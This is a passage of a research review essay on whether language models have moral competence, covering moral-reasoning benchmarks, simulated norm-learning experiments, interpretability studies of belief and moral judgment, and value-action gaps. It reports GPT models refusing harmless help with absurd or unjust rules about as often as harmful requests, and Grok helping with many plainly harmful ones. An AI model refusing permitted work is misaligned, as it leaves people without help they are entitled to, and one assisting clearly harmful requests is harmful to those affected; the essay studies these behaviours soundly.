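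They then took 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. Three of the six models were now worse than the public at identifying what mattered, though the difference was modest. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did worst, the estimates imply that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41 per cent of the time. The judges also rated professional philosophers no higher than the public. Either philosophical training doesn't help with such cases, or the ratings partly reflect something else, such as style.

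The models in that experiment are now old, and one of the researchers, the philosopher Seth Lazar, has since worked on a larger test with 1,000 cases. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he reports that newer models listed much the same morally relevant features whether or not the case contained irrelevant details, an unrelated conversation or other distractions. He concludes that models can "see right through the noise". But the test compares a model's list with its own earlier list, and the two could agree but both be wrong. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy, though a very small model did get confused.

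Even a model that notices the right features may not give them the right weight. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) mentions an experiment in which irrelevant emotional context changed models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. This result could be true alongside the finding that models notice the right features, because it concerns the conclusions they reach.

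### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) describes an attempt to grade moral reasoning without assuming that each dilemma has one right answer. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for what a good analysis should include or avoid, over 23,000 in total for 1,000 dilemmas. Another language model then checks the tested model's answer against each criterion. In a trial with 30 of the dilemmas, good analyses that experts had written for opposite conclusions scored about the same, so the criteria don't seem to favour one side.

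Leading models typically score between 60 and 75 per cent. Zhu and Lazar argue that these scores understate the models' ability, because even a good analysis leaves out some relevant points. They asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had. The lists from three leading models covered between 84 and 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included. Zhu and Lazar also judged 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria to be more specific than the original instructions allowed. After other models rewrote those criteria, the average score rose from 71 to 89 per cent.

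Their argument is a good reason not to treat a score of 70 as a failure, especially as nobody knows what people would score on the same task. It is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy, and some much smaller models covered nearly as many of the philosophers' points as the leading models did. Even small models may know a lot about ethics, or a long list of general considerations may cover most of what a philosopher would write about any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

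Lazar thinks models are now good at analysing single cases, and that the harder problem is whether their judgments fit together. He describes an experiment in which researchers wrote 100 series of seven statements, each more desirable than the last. A series might, for example, describe larger and larger gifts to a hospital. If a model prefers a small gift to some other outcome, it should prefer a large gift to that outcome at least as often. The best models were consistent 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a model that had only learned to predict text. They seemed less consistent about subjects unlike those in their later training. This gives some support to Haas and colleagues' worry, because a model that only reproduces good answers would have trouble where it had seen few of them.

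### Rules and the authority behind them

Elliot Turiel's questions about hitting and pyjamas are so well known that a model could have learned the answers from a textbook. An experiment by Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali tests part of the moral/conventional distinction less directly. The researchers asked models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, in cases where helping would hurt nobody. For comparison, they also made requests that the models had good reason to refuse.

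OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate. Grok, from the company xAI, usually helped with both, including many requests that were obviously harmful. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, but sometimes defended rules that didn't deserve to be followed. A model that refuses whenever there is a rule treats every rule as a command, as Piaget and Kohlberg thought small children do. But Lazar attributes the refusals to how developers train models to follow rules, not to a lack of ability. A model might identify a rule as absurd and still refuse, so the refusals don't show that it can't tell a moral wrong from a broken rule.

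### Is it only imitation?

The facsimile problem seems to depend on the assumption that people do something better than reproduce patterns. Joel Leibo and colleagues reply that people may also judge what is appropriate by completing learned patterns. A guest at a funeral, for example, probably speaks quietly because that is what people like him do at funerals, not because he has worked it out from principles. If most everyday moral behaviour is like this, showing that a model completes patterns doesn't show that it lacks something people have.

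Some evidence from children supports this. Many children copy useless actions without being able to explain why, and three-year-olds may infer a rule from watching one stranger push a snail shell. Keller and Eisenmann make the related point that a simple training objective doesn't imply that what the system learns is simple. Critics often assume otherwise, reasoning that a system trained only to predict text can only have memorised patterns in it.

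Still, some patterns are more useful than others. Claude was completing a pattern when it decided that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. A model that took into account what Adu could see would also be completing a pattern, but it would get the right answer. Similarly, a model that has learned to associate lying with wrongness will misjudge the surprise party, while one that has learned what makes lying wrong may not. "Only imitation" describes a real difference if it means that an answer depends on features that usually accompany the right answer in the training text, rather than on what makes it right.

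People make this kind of mistake too. Adults confuse what is common with what is right, and the wording of a question can determine whether they judge an accident by its outcome or by the person's intention. People and models therefore differ partly in degree, and tests that change one detail at a time can measure that difference. Finding out how a model arrives at its answers requires measuring what happens inside it.

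Leibo and colleagues' reply concerns applying norms, and leaves open whether anything motivates a model to follow them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current models don't have it. Haas and colleagues' definition is less demanding, but a model that meets it could still name the right action and not take it. Learning from a community also involves correcting the patterns one starts with. In a country where mourners are expected to wail, the funeral guest can learn this from the way people look at him. A written test with a fixed answer doesn't show whether a model could do the same.

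## Interactive experiments: can language models learn an unfamiliar norm?

Researchers have tested whether language models can learn a community's norms from its reactions, as the funeral guest can, by putting them in small artificial communities whose rules the models have to discover.

### Learning a norm and recalling one

Gillian Hadfield, an economist who studies how societies make and enforce rules, and her colleagues Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use the term normative competence for the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust to them. A newcomer can fail at any of these steps. He may not notice that people have stopped talking to him, he may think they object to his accent when they object to his shoes, or he may know they object to his shoes and keep wearing them.

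Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, distinguishes the ability to learn unfamiliar norms from knowing a list of norms. She claims that a person placed in any human community, at any time in history, could work out its norms by observation. That may be optimistic, but the distinction matters for language models because their training data contains so much about norms. A model that joins the back of the queue in a simulated café may only be relying on patterns from that data, not learning the norm by observation.

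Researchers therefore use arbitrary norms, like the taboo on harmless berries in the simulated societies. As Hadfield points out, a newcomer could guess that a group has a rule about sharing food, because such a rule is useful almost anywhere. Nobody could guess that a café's customers must queue in a zigzag, so a model that reliably follows that rule must have learned it in the café. However, using arbitrary norms makes the test harder than ordinary life, where many norms have a purpose that helps a newcomer guess them.

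### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) places language models in a simulated café laid out as a grid. Six to ten characters move around it, each in an orange, green or blue shirt. A language model controls one of them, the newcomer, and simple programs control the rest. On each turn, the newcomer moves one square or waits. Its task is easy, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, but the café also has an unstated norm. Characters can break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone then appears on the violator for one turn. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation and earns 10 for each of its two goals. Because the instructions mention the penalty, the experiment tests whether a model can learn and apply a norm, not whether the norm itself motivates the model.

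The 50 norms fall into four families. Access norms restrict where characters may go, for example by forbidding them to leave through the bottom door. Procedure norms restrict how or when they may move, for example by allowing movement only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of the queue. Allocation norms divide what the customers share. For example, people in orange shirts might have to leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right.

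The newcomer has 200 turns to learn the norm. After each turn, the model writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. At least one other character ignores the norm, so there are violations to learn from. The model then takes its final guess into new tests, three in the same café and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. The model passes only if it reaches both goals without violating the norm, which Li and colleagues call joint success.

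In the café, Claude Opus 5 achieved joint success in 55.3 per cent of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. Four smaller models each scored 3.3 per cent or less. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in the new settings (51.3 per cent), so it hadn't just learned a route through the café.

The models had little trouble with the task itself, since Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7 per cent of its goals. They could also follow a norm once they knew it. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success rose from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from failing to work out the norm.

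People reached 88 per cent when Li and colleagues counted only the best human performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. Li and colleagues wanted to confirm that people can pass the tests, and the score doesn't show whether an average person would do better than Claude Opus 5.

Joint success may also overstate what the models had learned, because their final guesses often included rules the café didn't have. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 wrote down, 43 per cent were invented and another 29 per cent only repeated its instructions. For one norm, it described the bend in the queue correctly but added a compulsory way out and several areas to keep clear. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they decide there is a right way to treat a broken snail shell. The invented rules are often harmless, since a customer who avoids a permitted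 part of the floor can still get to the counter.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

Li and colleagues measured how much a model's guess improved after different kinds of evidence. It improved most after the newcomer broke the norm, less after another character broke it, and hardly at all after others complied. Most of the people who took the tests said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

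In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another group. Between turns 40 and 96, the other characters made 173 such moves, and none drew a red X. Every violation in this café draws one, so the first of those moves was enough to refute the belief. The model gave up the belief only when one of its own moves drew a penalty. Someone who learned a village's customs this way would have to break each one first. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan designed simulated agents that did better with evidence from others' behavior, but they built in the assumption that most people comply.

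Part of the difference may arise because the experiment gave the models better access to their own mistakes than to other characters'. A red X on another character appeared only in the picture of the café, and only for one turn. When the newcomer broke the norm, the written prompt mentioned it as well. The model's memory held the last ten turns and a few earlier ones with penalties. Its records noted whether the newcomer had received a penalty, but apparently not whether anyone else had.

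This doesn't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance. The 173 moves came at about three a turn, so its memory would usually have held around thirty of them. But to notice them, it had to work out distances from lists of positions and keep track of who belonged to which group.

Programs that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning did much worse than the leading models. Li and colleagues gave them a million turns of practice on each norm, and they mostly learned to stand still. They waited on more than half of their turns, and in about a fifth of the café tests they waited on every turn. Without the penalties, one of the two designs had reached every goal. The programs responded to sanctions but couldn't reliably tell which behaviour had caused them, and a learner with that problem can avoid sanctions by doing nothing.

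Li and colleagues also gave a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, extra training on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. In the most successful version, the model practised both choosing permitted moves and judging whether other characters' moves broke the norm. Its average accuracy on these exercises rose from 39.7 to 70.2 per cent, even with norms it hadn't practised. But when it had to discover a new norm in the café, its joint success rate rose only from 0 to 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 tests (three for each of the 17 norms). Its guesses still hardly changed after it saw what happened to others.

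Another version practised only judging other characters. It scored about 80 per cent on that exercise but never achieved joint success in the café, so recognising violations wasn't enough to learn and follow a norm. The model is too small for these results to show what the same training would do for a leading model.

### Copying what nobody enforces

Hadfield also co-authored *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which reports the other main experiment. The community is two language models that discuss difficult exam questions, and a third model joins as a newcomer. The two regulars follow one of 48 arbitrary norms about how to write. For example, every message might have to include a lightning-bolt emoji, or replace "and" with the invented word "drendal". If the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, the regulars share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer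 the question. Otherwise, they reply only with "No response."

This sanction carries less information than a red X, because it applies to a whole message and doesn't show which part was wrong. Newcomers that had only a memory of their last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. But nobody had told these newcomers that there was a norm, and their instructions only encouraged them to find constructive ways of restarting a discussion if the others seemed unwilling. A person who gets silence from two colleagues will wonder what he has done to annoy them, but "No response." on a computer often means a technical fault. The newcomers may therefore have failed at the first step of normative competence, which is recognising a sanction as a sanction.

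Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer an editor, a second language model that rewrote its messages to suit the community. They tried four designs. The simplest editor read transcripts of the regulars' discussions and made the newcomer's message match them. The second first wrote down what the norm seemed to be, and the third compared the regulars' messages with newcomer messages that had been refused. The fourth, meant to use theory of mind, recorded the newcomer's guess and doubts about the norm, estimated what each regular believed it to be, and combined these into a new guess.

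The editors helped considerably overall, but unevenly. The simplest design did best, with about 61 per cent of its messages following the norm. On average across the designs, messages followed norms that required a symbol or a fixed phrase 61 per cent of the time, but followed norms that required a word an exact number of times only 17 per cent of the time. The low figure for counting is weak evidence about norm learning, because a model can learn such a rule and still miscount.

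Wynn and colleagues examined the theory-of-mind editor more closely on six norms, using a small model, Qwen3 8B. Messages followed the norm 20.0 per cent of the time with this editor, compared with 2.1 per cent with the editor that only wrote down a norm and applied it. Reasoning about other people's beliefs may not explain the difference, because the theory-of-mind editor also received the newcomer's own messages, called the model five times per update instead of once, and had instructions to look for small symbols and formatting. Six norms are also too few for a firm conclusion, because results varied so much between them.

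Adding a further layer, about what the regulars thought of the newcomer, raised the figure by only about one percentage point. Theory of mind helped little here because both regulars knew the norm and followed it, so their beliefs about it added no information beyond what was already in their messages.

In the next experiment, the regulars also had personal habits that nobody enforced, such as drawing a star or using the word "side". The editors copied these too. Models that followed the norm better also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Once, the theory-of-mind editor correctly identified the lightning bolt as compulsory, but also listed the star, "side" and the invented word "velmish". The editors designed to use information about sanctions copied somewhat less. The simplest editor was instructed to make messages consistent with the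 patterns in the transcripts, so its copying is unsurprising.

Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the regulars long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Both the newcomer and its editor knew about the limit. A selective learner would drop the sonnet and keep the emoji. Instead, with nearly every design and model, the newcomer gave fewer correct answers and followed the norm less. For Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model in the editor's role, both figures fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. They contrast the models with children, who copy useless actions less when doing so leaves the experimenter worse off.

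Continued copying would explain the drop, but the transcripts might also explain it, since an emoji is harder to spot among sonnets. The contrast with children is also weaker than it looks. Copying in the debates harmed only the newcomer, and children who raced an orangutan puppet for a reward kept copying useless actions too, even though it made them lose.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Li and colleagues also tested for imitation, with a more favourable result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit that drew no sanctions, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. The model still passed every test on six of the norms. It did worse on the other two, both of which forbade using a particular door. On one of these, it treated the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.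 It never treated the habit itself as the café's norm.

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than most of the models in the debates. The newcomer there was Gemma-3 4B, and small models learned almost nothing in the café either. The evidence also differed, because a red X identifies a single move as wrong, while after a refusal the learner has to compare whole messages, or leave out the star and see whether the regulars still answer. The kind of behaviour may matter too, since language models readily pick up the style of any text they are given, and walking around a café gives them no text to continue.

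The debates should have been easier in one respect, because each distracting habit belonged to an individual regular, whereas everyone in the café shared the same one. If one regular never draws a star and the other keeps talking to that regular anyway, the star can't be compulsory. The editors failed to use this evidence, much as GPT-5.6 Sol failed to use the 173 moves.

The two teams also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied a habit, while Li and colleagues counted how often it passed the test, which it could do even if it copied the pauses. Li and colleagues' result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't succeed by imitating, but not that it refrained from imitating. They had also chosen norms that the model had already mastered.

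The results are therefore compatible. A strong model that sees exactly which action is sanctioned can often identify the enforced rule, while weaker models copy much of what they see when they receive a vague refusal. Running the debates with GPT-5.6 Sol would help show whether the difference comes from the model or the evidence.

### Does failure show a missing capacity?

Claude Opus 5 passed more than half of its tests on norms it can't have read about, so Wynn and colleagues' claim that current systems lack the capacity to tell which behaviour a community enforces is too strong for this model. Even a model that fails every test may have the capacity but no good way of using it, and recent results on another test of hidden rules are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

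*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and people can solve each game in about 20 minutes or less. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.50 per cent. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

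Scores have kept rising. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with a specially adapted set-up, and that the winner of a separate competition on the games scored 72.56 per cent. Within six months, these results would have disproved a conclusion drawn in March that language models lacked the capacity to discover hidden rules.

Some of the improvement came from the set-up rather than better models. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and OpenAI's software summarised older material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize responded by defending its standard set-up as the fair way to compare models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats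 Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Fairness is a good reason to use the standard set-up for rankings, but to find out what a model can't do, we need to test it in the best set-up available. The café's ten-turn memory may have held the models back in a similar way.

The form in which a model records its guesses can matter too. *Schema* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes its theory of a game as a computer program and checks it against what has happened so far. This system completed one level in 279 actions, while a version that kept its theory in prose took 1,219. *Schema* concludes that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments. In the café, the models kept their guesses in prose. A program that checked every observed move would have rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's six-square rule at the first counterexample.

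Models may also have trouble perceiving the images. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and the results suggest that the originals may be hard partly because they are visual. If so, models may have missed some of the red Xs on other characters, which appeared only in the picture.

Models also neglect to test their guesses when no norms are involved. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) describes a language model that stated the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games without testing them. Making a model check more doesn't always help, because checks use up computation and moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's persistence with its six-square rule may therefore reflect a general weakness in testing hypotheses rather than the lack of a special capacity for norms.

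Progress on games may not carry over to norms, however. A game player learns from the effects of its own moves, and a wrong move does little harm. In a community, a newcomer can learn a great deal by watching others, and its own mistakes may offend somebody. The models in the café were weakest at learning from others, which the games don't test. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wynn and colleagues tested the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two lead the index of capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. They would probably learn a café's norm from their own mistakes faster than the older models did, but they might still learn little from a red X on somebody else.

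## Measurements inside language models: belief and moral judgment

A model that correctly answers a question about a false-belief story might be relying on remembered stories, on mechanisms for reasoning about minds, or on something more general. The answer alone isn't enough to tell which. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can measure what happens inside the model as it answers, and change one part at a time to see whether the answer changes.

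### Copying one part of a model's work

A language model holds a long list of numbers for each piece of text, and its layers update these lists one after another. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier pieces of text to later ones. For example, a head might bring a street name from the start of a story to the end of a question about the story. The model calculates the next word from the list for the final piece, so its answer depends heavily on the information the heads have brought there.

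To find out what a head contributes, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect. They record the head's output on the first prompt, then run the second prompt with the recorded output in place of the head's own. If the model's preference between two possible answers shifts, the head carries information about the difference between the prompts. Researchers measure the shift in logits, and a shift of one logit multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by about 2.7.

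### Beliefs, photographs and Python

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) applies this method mainly to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 1,920 heads in 48 layers. In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model has to predict where Alice would go to find it. In a matching story, Alice watches the move before she leaves.

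The photograph prompts replace Alice's belief with a picture of the truck, taken before or after the move. Autistic children mostly passed a test of this kind even when they failed the belief version. The third set of prompts uses a few lines of Python code instead of a story. The code defines two lists, *a* and *b*, then changes an item in *a*, and the model has to say what *b* contains. The list *b* still has the old item if it is a copy of *a*, like a photograph from before the move, but it has the new item if *b* is only another name for *a*.

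A head that affects the answer about Alice might carry the information that her belief is out of date, or only the name of a street. Sahin and colleagues tested which it was with pairs of prompts that had the same correct answer. In one prompt, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, so she will go to Elm Avenue. In the other, she sees the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she will also go to Elm Avenue. If a head carries only the street name, copying its output from the first prompt to the second should change nothing. If it carries the information that her belief is out of date, copying it should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the wrong answer to both prompts.

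The heads that responded to outdated beliefs were mostly in layers 29 to 35. The heads that retrieved the answer were a largely separate group, mostly in layers 36 to 46. When two prompts differed both in whether Alice was up to date and in the correct answer, the sum of the two kinds of effect predicted the pattern across all the heads with a correlation of 0.98. The model therefore seems to detect that Alice's information is out of date and then retrieve the old location instead of the new one. Google's Gemma-2-27B showed the same arrangement.

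Mostly the same heads detected outdated photographs and outdated copies of a list in code. The correlation between the heads' effects was 0.76 for beliefs and photographs, and 0.87 for beliefs and code. Two tasks could still send different signals through the same heads, so Sahin and colleagues calculated the average difference in the output of 22 heads between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added it to the output of those heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. This moved the model towards the wrong answer by 23.2 logits more than a random change of the same size did. The difference calculated from belief prompts moved it by 20.9 logits, and the one from code prompts by 15.6.

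The signals transferred less well in the other directions. On photograph prompts, the belief signal had 68 per cent of the effect of the photograph signal, and the code signal had only 23 per cent. In a further experiment, Sahin and colleagues added the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories to the model's internal numbers just before most of the retrieval heads. Those heads then drew more on the old location, but this did not reliably change the model's answer, which was the old location in only 31 per cent of the stories where Alice had seen the move.

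Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs, and they don't settle whether the models reason about minds at all. Their three stories have a regular structure, so a model might need only a very abstract template to answer questions about them. They didn't test desires, intentions, beliefs about other beliefs, or the deliberately difficult stories that ExploreToM generates.

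In each of their prompts, something also changes after Alice, the camera or the program has recorded it, which matters for moral judgment. Nothing changes in the case of the traveller who takes the wrong suitcase. She was wrong from the start, so heads that detect outdated information might not respond to her mistake.

### The comparison with brain imaging

Studies of the human brain seem to show roughly the opposite pattern. According to Sahin and colleagues, the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to photographs, maps or signs with the same false content. They also cite evidence that activity there reflects what somebody believes but not whether the belief is true. The heads in Qwen2.5-14B instead respond to whether information is out of date, regardless of whether it belongs to a person, a photograph or a program.

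Researchers usually interpret the imaging results to mean that people have a specialised system for reasoning about minds. There are dissenting papers, including one on whether comparing beliefs with photographs tests theory of mind or just working memory.

Even if the usual interpretation is right, the two methods measure different things. Imaging shows how active a brain region is, while copying a head's output shows how that head affects the model's answer. An imaging study that subtracts the response to photographs from the response to beliefs also removes any activity they share. People could therefore have a specialised system for beliefs and still use general-purpose processes to notice that information is out of date.

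### Does anything inside the models belong to belief alone?

Experiments on other models mostly support the idea of general machinery. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied stories in which two people each fill a container with a different drink. In one experiment with Llama-3-70B, the correct answer was coffee for the first story and tea for the second. Copying the model's late internal state from the second story into the first changed the answer from coffee to tea. Copying an earlier state changed it to beer, the other drink in the first story. At that stage the model apparently held something like "the first drink" and had not yet retrieved the word. Keeping track of items by their order would be useful for many tasks besides tracking beliefs.

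*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models on sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Changing the part of the model's state that held the colour altered answers about both Anna's belief and reality, so that part did not separate the two. A different part, active at the end of the question, selected which colour to report, using distinct selectors for belief and reality.

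But these models do not seem to treat belief as a separate case. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers found that a selector they had identified for one kind of unreal situation also worked for others. For example, a selector for "if things were different" also had considerable control over answers about what Alice believed and about how things were yesterday. The models seem to distinguish how things are from how they are according to some belief, picture or supposition.

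The best evidence for a specialised part comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an AI system that designs and runs such experiments. When the system switched off a single attention head in Pythia-1B, a very small model, accuracy on questions about a person's false belief fell from 86 to 34 per cent, while accuracy on questions about the facts remained at 71 per cent. However, this result compares beliefs only with facts. Switching off a head that processes whatever a sentence attributes to a source, including a map or a photograph, would produce the same result.

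### Is there a moral part of the model?

Moral verdicts raise a similar question. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". If copying a head's output changes the next word from "wrong" to "justified", the head could be responding to any of these three features.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested these three readings with 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in a pair differ by only a word or so, but one describes something better than the other. In a moral pair, somebody either comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs differ in prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), manners (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), taste or good reasoning. The rest, such as a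 harvest after steady rain or after severe drought, involve no conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept those for which at least four raters agreed with the intended category.

Liga and colleagues had already used a different set of prompts to identify, in each of 14 models, the ten heads that looked most specifically moral. Raw effects are misleading here because almost every head has a larger effect on moral prompts than on neutral ones. Judged by raw effect, 442 of the 512 heads in one model would have counted as moral. The researchers therefore calculated the ten heads' share of the total effect on each new pair. If the heads were specifically moral, their share should have been larger for moral pairs than for pairs about manners or prudence.

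The heads' share was no larger for moral pairs than for other norms. The share for moral pairs divided by the share for other norms was 1.00 when the prompts ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when they ended in "is". Even without the word "morally", the heads had four to five times the share of ten heads chosen at random, so they weren't responding only to that word.

These heads seem to be part of a general mechanism for evaluation, so even "normative" may be too narrow a label for them. When the prompts ended in "is", the heads had the same share for pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle.

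The models also rely on the ten heads for moral questions that Liga and colleagues didn't write. The researchers took 400 one-sentence scenarios from a collection called ETHICS, half acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable. Removing the ten heads' contribution reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on the two halves by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

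The heads may partly serve to put a judgment into words like "good" and "wrong". When the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead, only about half of them were affected more by removing these heads than by removing any of the random sets.

### Features that follow a word

Researchers also search for "features", which are recurring patterns in a model's internal numbers that a second program extracts. Liga and colleagues found features that were active on moral prompts and barely active on neutral ones, as a representation of morality would be. But most of these features responded mainly to the word "morally". They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a moral phrase, and almost inactive for a moral phrase that ended in "is". A researcher who compared only moral prompts containing "morally" with neutral prompts lacking it could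 easily have mistaken these features for representations of moral concepts.

The models nevertheless distinguish moral matters from others. Liga and colleagues gave them five examples, then had them complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". The models favoured the same standard as the human raters in 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among the five standards. They could often tell moral matters from others even when the topic was the same. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. In 84 per cent of such comparisons, the models gave more probability to moral words when the risk fell on somebody else.

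This information had only a small effect on the verdicts. When Liga and colleagues removed or altered it in eight of the smaller models, the preference for the better phrase in a moral pair fell by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of them. Naming the standard is also only part of drawing the moral/conventional distinction. These prompts didn't test whether the models would still call mocking a child wrong if an authority allowed it.

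In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked in models of up to 70 billion weights for the five categories into which one theory divides morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each category had a pattern in the models' internal numbers that distinguished it from breaches of convention, even in models trained only to predict text. Strengthening a pattern nearly always shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected direction.

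This finding is good evidence that the models' answers depend on an organised representation of moral topics. Yu and colleagues regard it as evidence that models do more than mimic moral language, but it doesn't rule out imitation, because a system that imitated moral talk very well would also need to keep track of whether the topic was loyalty or harm.

### Between memorised text and a special faculty

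A signal from photograph prompts or Python code changed where Qwen2.5-14B said Alice would go, which should not have happened if the model had answered the belief stories by recalling similar ones. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of surface imitation. Sahin and colleagues found general machinery that the model applies to beliefs, among other things, and no sign of a faculty devoted to minds. In principle, then, a learner doesn't seem to need a specialised system for beliefs to predict where a person with outdated information will look, but it does need some way of keeping that information separate from the facts.

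General-purpose mechanisms can respond to what makes an answer right. Alice's outdated information determines where she will go, so a head that detects that it is outdated does more than recognize familiar plots. The evaluation heads found by Liga and colleagues are harder to interpret. They help the model call mocking a crying child wrong, but the measurements don't establish why the model evaluates mocking negatively, which we would need to know to distinguish moral competence from moral performance.

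People may also make moral judgments using general processes. Heyes thinks that such processes build most of human norm psychology, and even the specialised mechanisms that Sripada and Stich proposed deal with norms of every kind. Yu and colleagues cite imaging studies in which different moral concerns activated overlapping parts of the brain in distinguishable patterns. This loosely resembles Liga and colleagues' finding that moral and other verdicts share a pathway in the model, which still represents the standard being applied. So a model that judges theft and rudeness with the same heads doesn't necessarily lack something that people have.

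These conclusions rest mostly on experiments with small open models. The largest model Liga and colleagues tested had 14 billion weights, and Sahin and colleagues tested only two models, but Prakash and colleagues also found their mechanism in a model with 405 billion weights. The prompts were short, and researchers usually measured only the next word. Models that reason in writing before they answer could combine the same parts in ways that these measurements would miss.

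None of these experiments tested moral judgments that depend on someone's false belief. Researchers could write pairs of stories in which a person causes the same harm, knowingly in one story and because of outdated information in the other. They could then copy the output of the heads that detect outdated information from one story to the other, to see whether those heads also affect how harshly the model judges the person.

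## Conduct and retraining: do a model's stated values govern what it does?

A model may judge an act wrong and still perform it when its task rewards doing so. To find out whether a model's stated values affect its behavior, researchers have to compare those values with its actions.

### Comparing two kinds of answer

Psychologists call the difference between what people say they value and what they do the value-action gap. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) looked for this gap in seven language models. They asked each model whether it agreed with each of 56 values in settings such as work in India, then had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The two answers conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of cases.

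Some of these conflicts are doubtful. One model rejected "social power" at work but chose an action in which a manager delegates tasks and holds the team to its deadlines. Someone who dislikes domination could do that without going against their values. The models also only chose from sentences describing actions, so the experiment tested whether two kinds of answer agree.

An older study, *Language Model Moral Competence* (Nunes and colleagues, 2024), has the same limit. In it, GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's answers to a questionnaire about moral principles accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for people.

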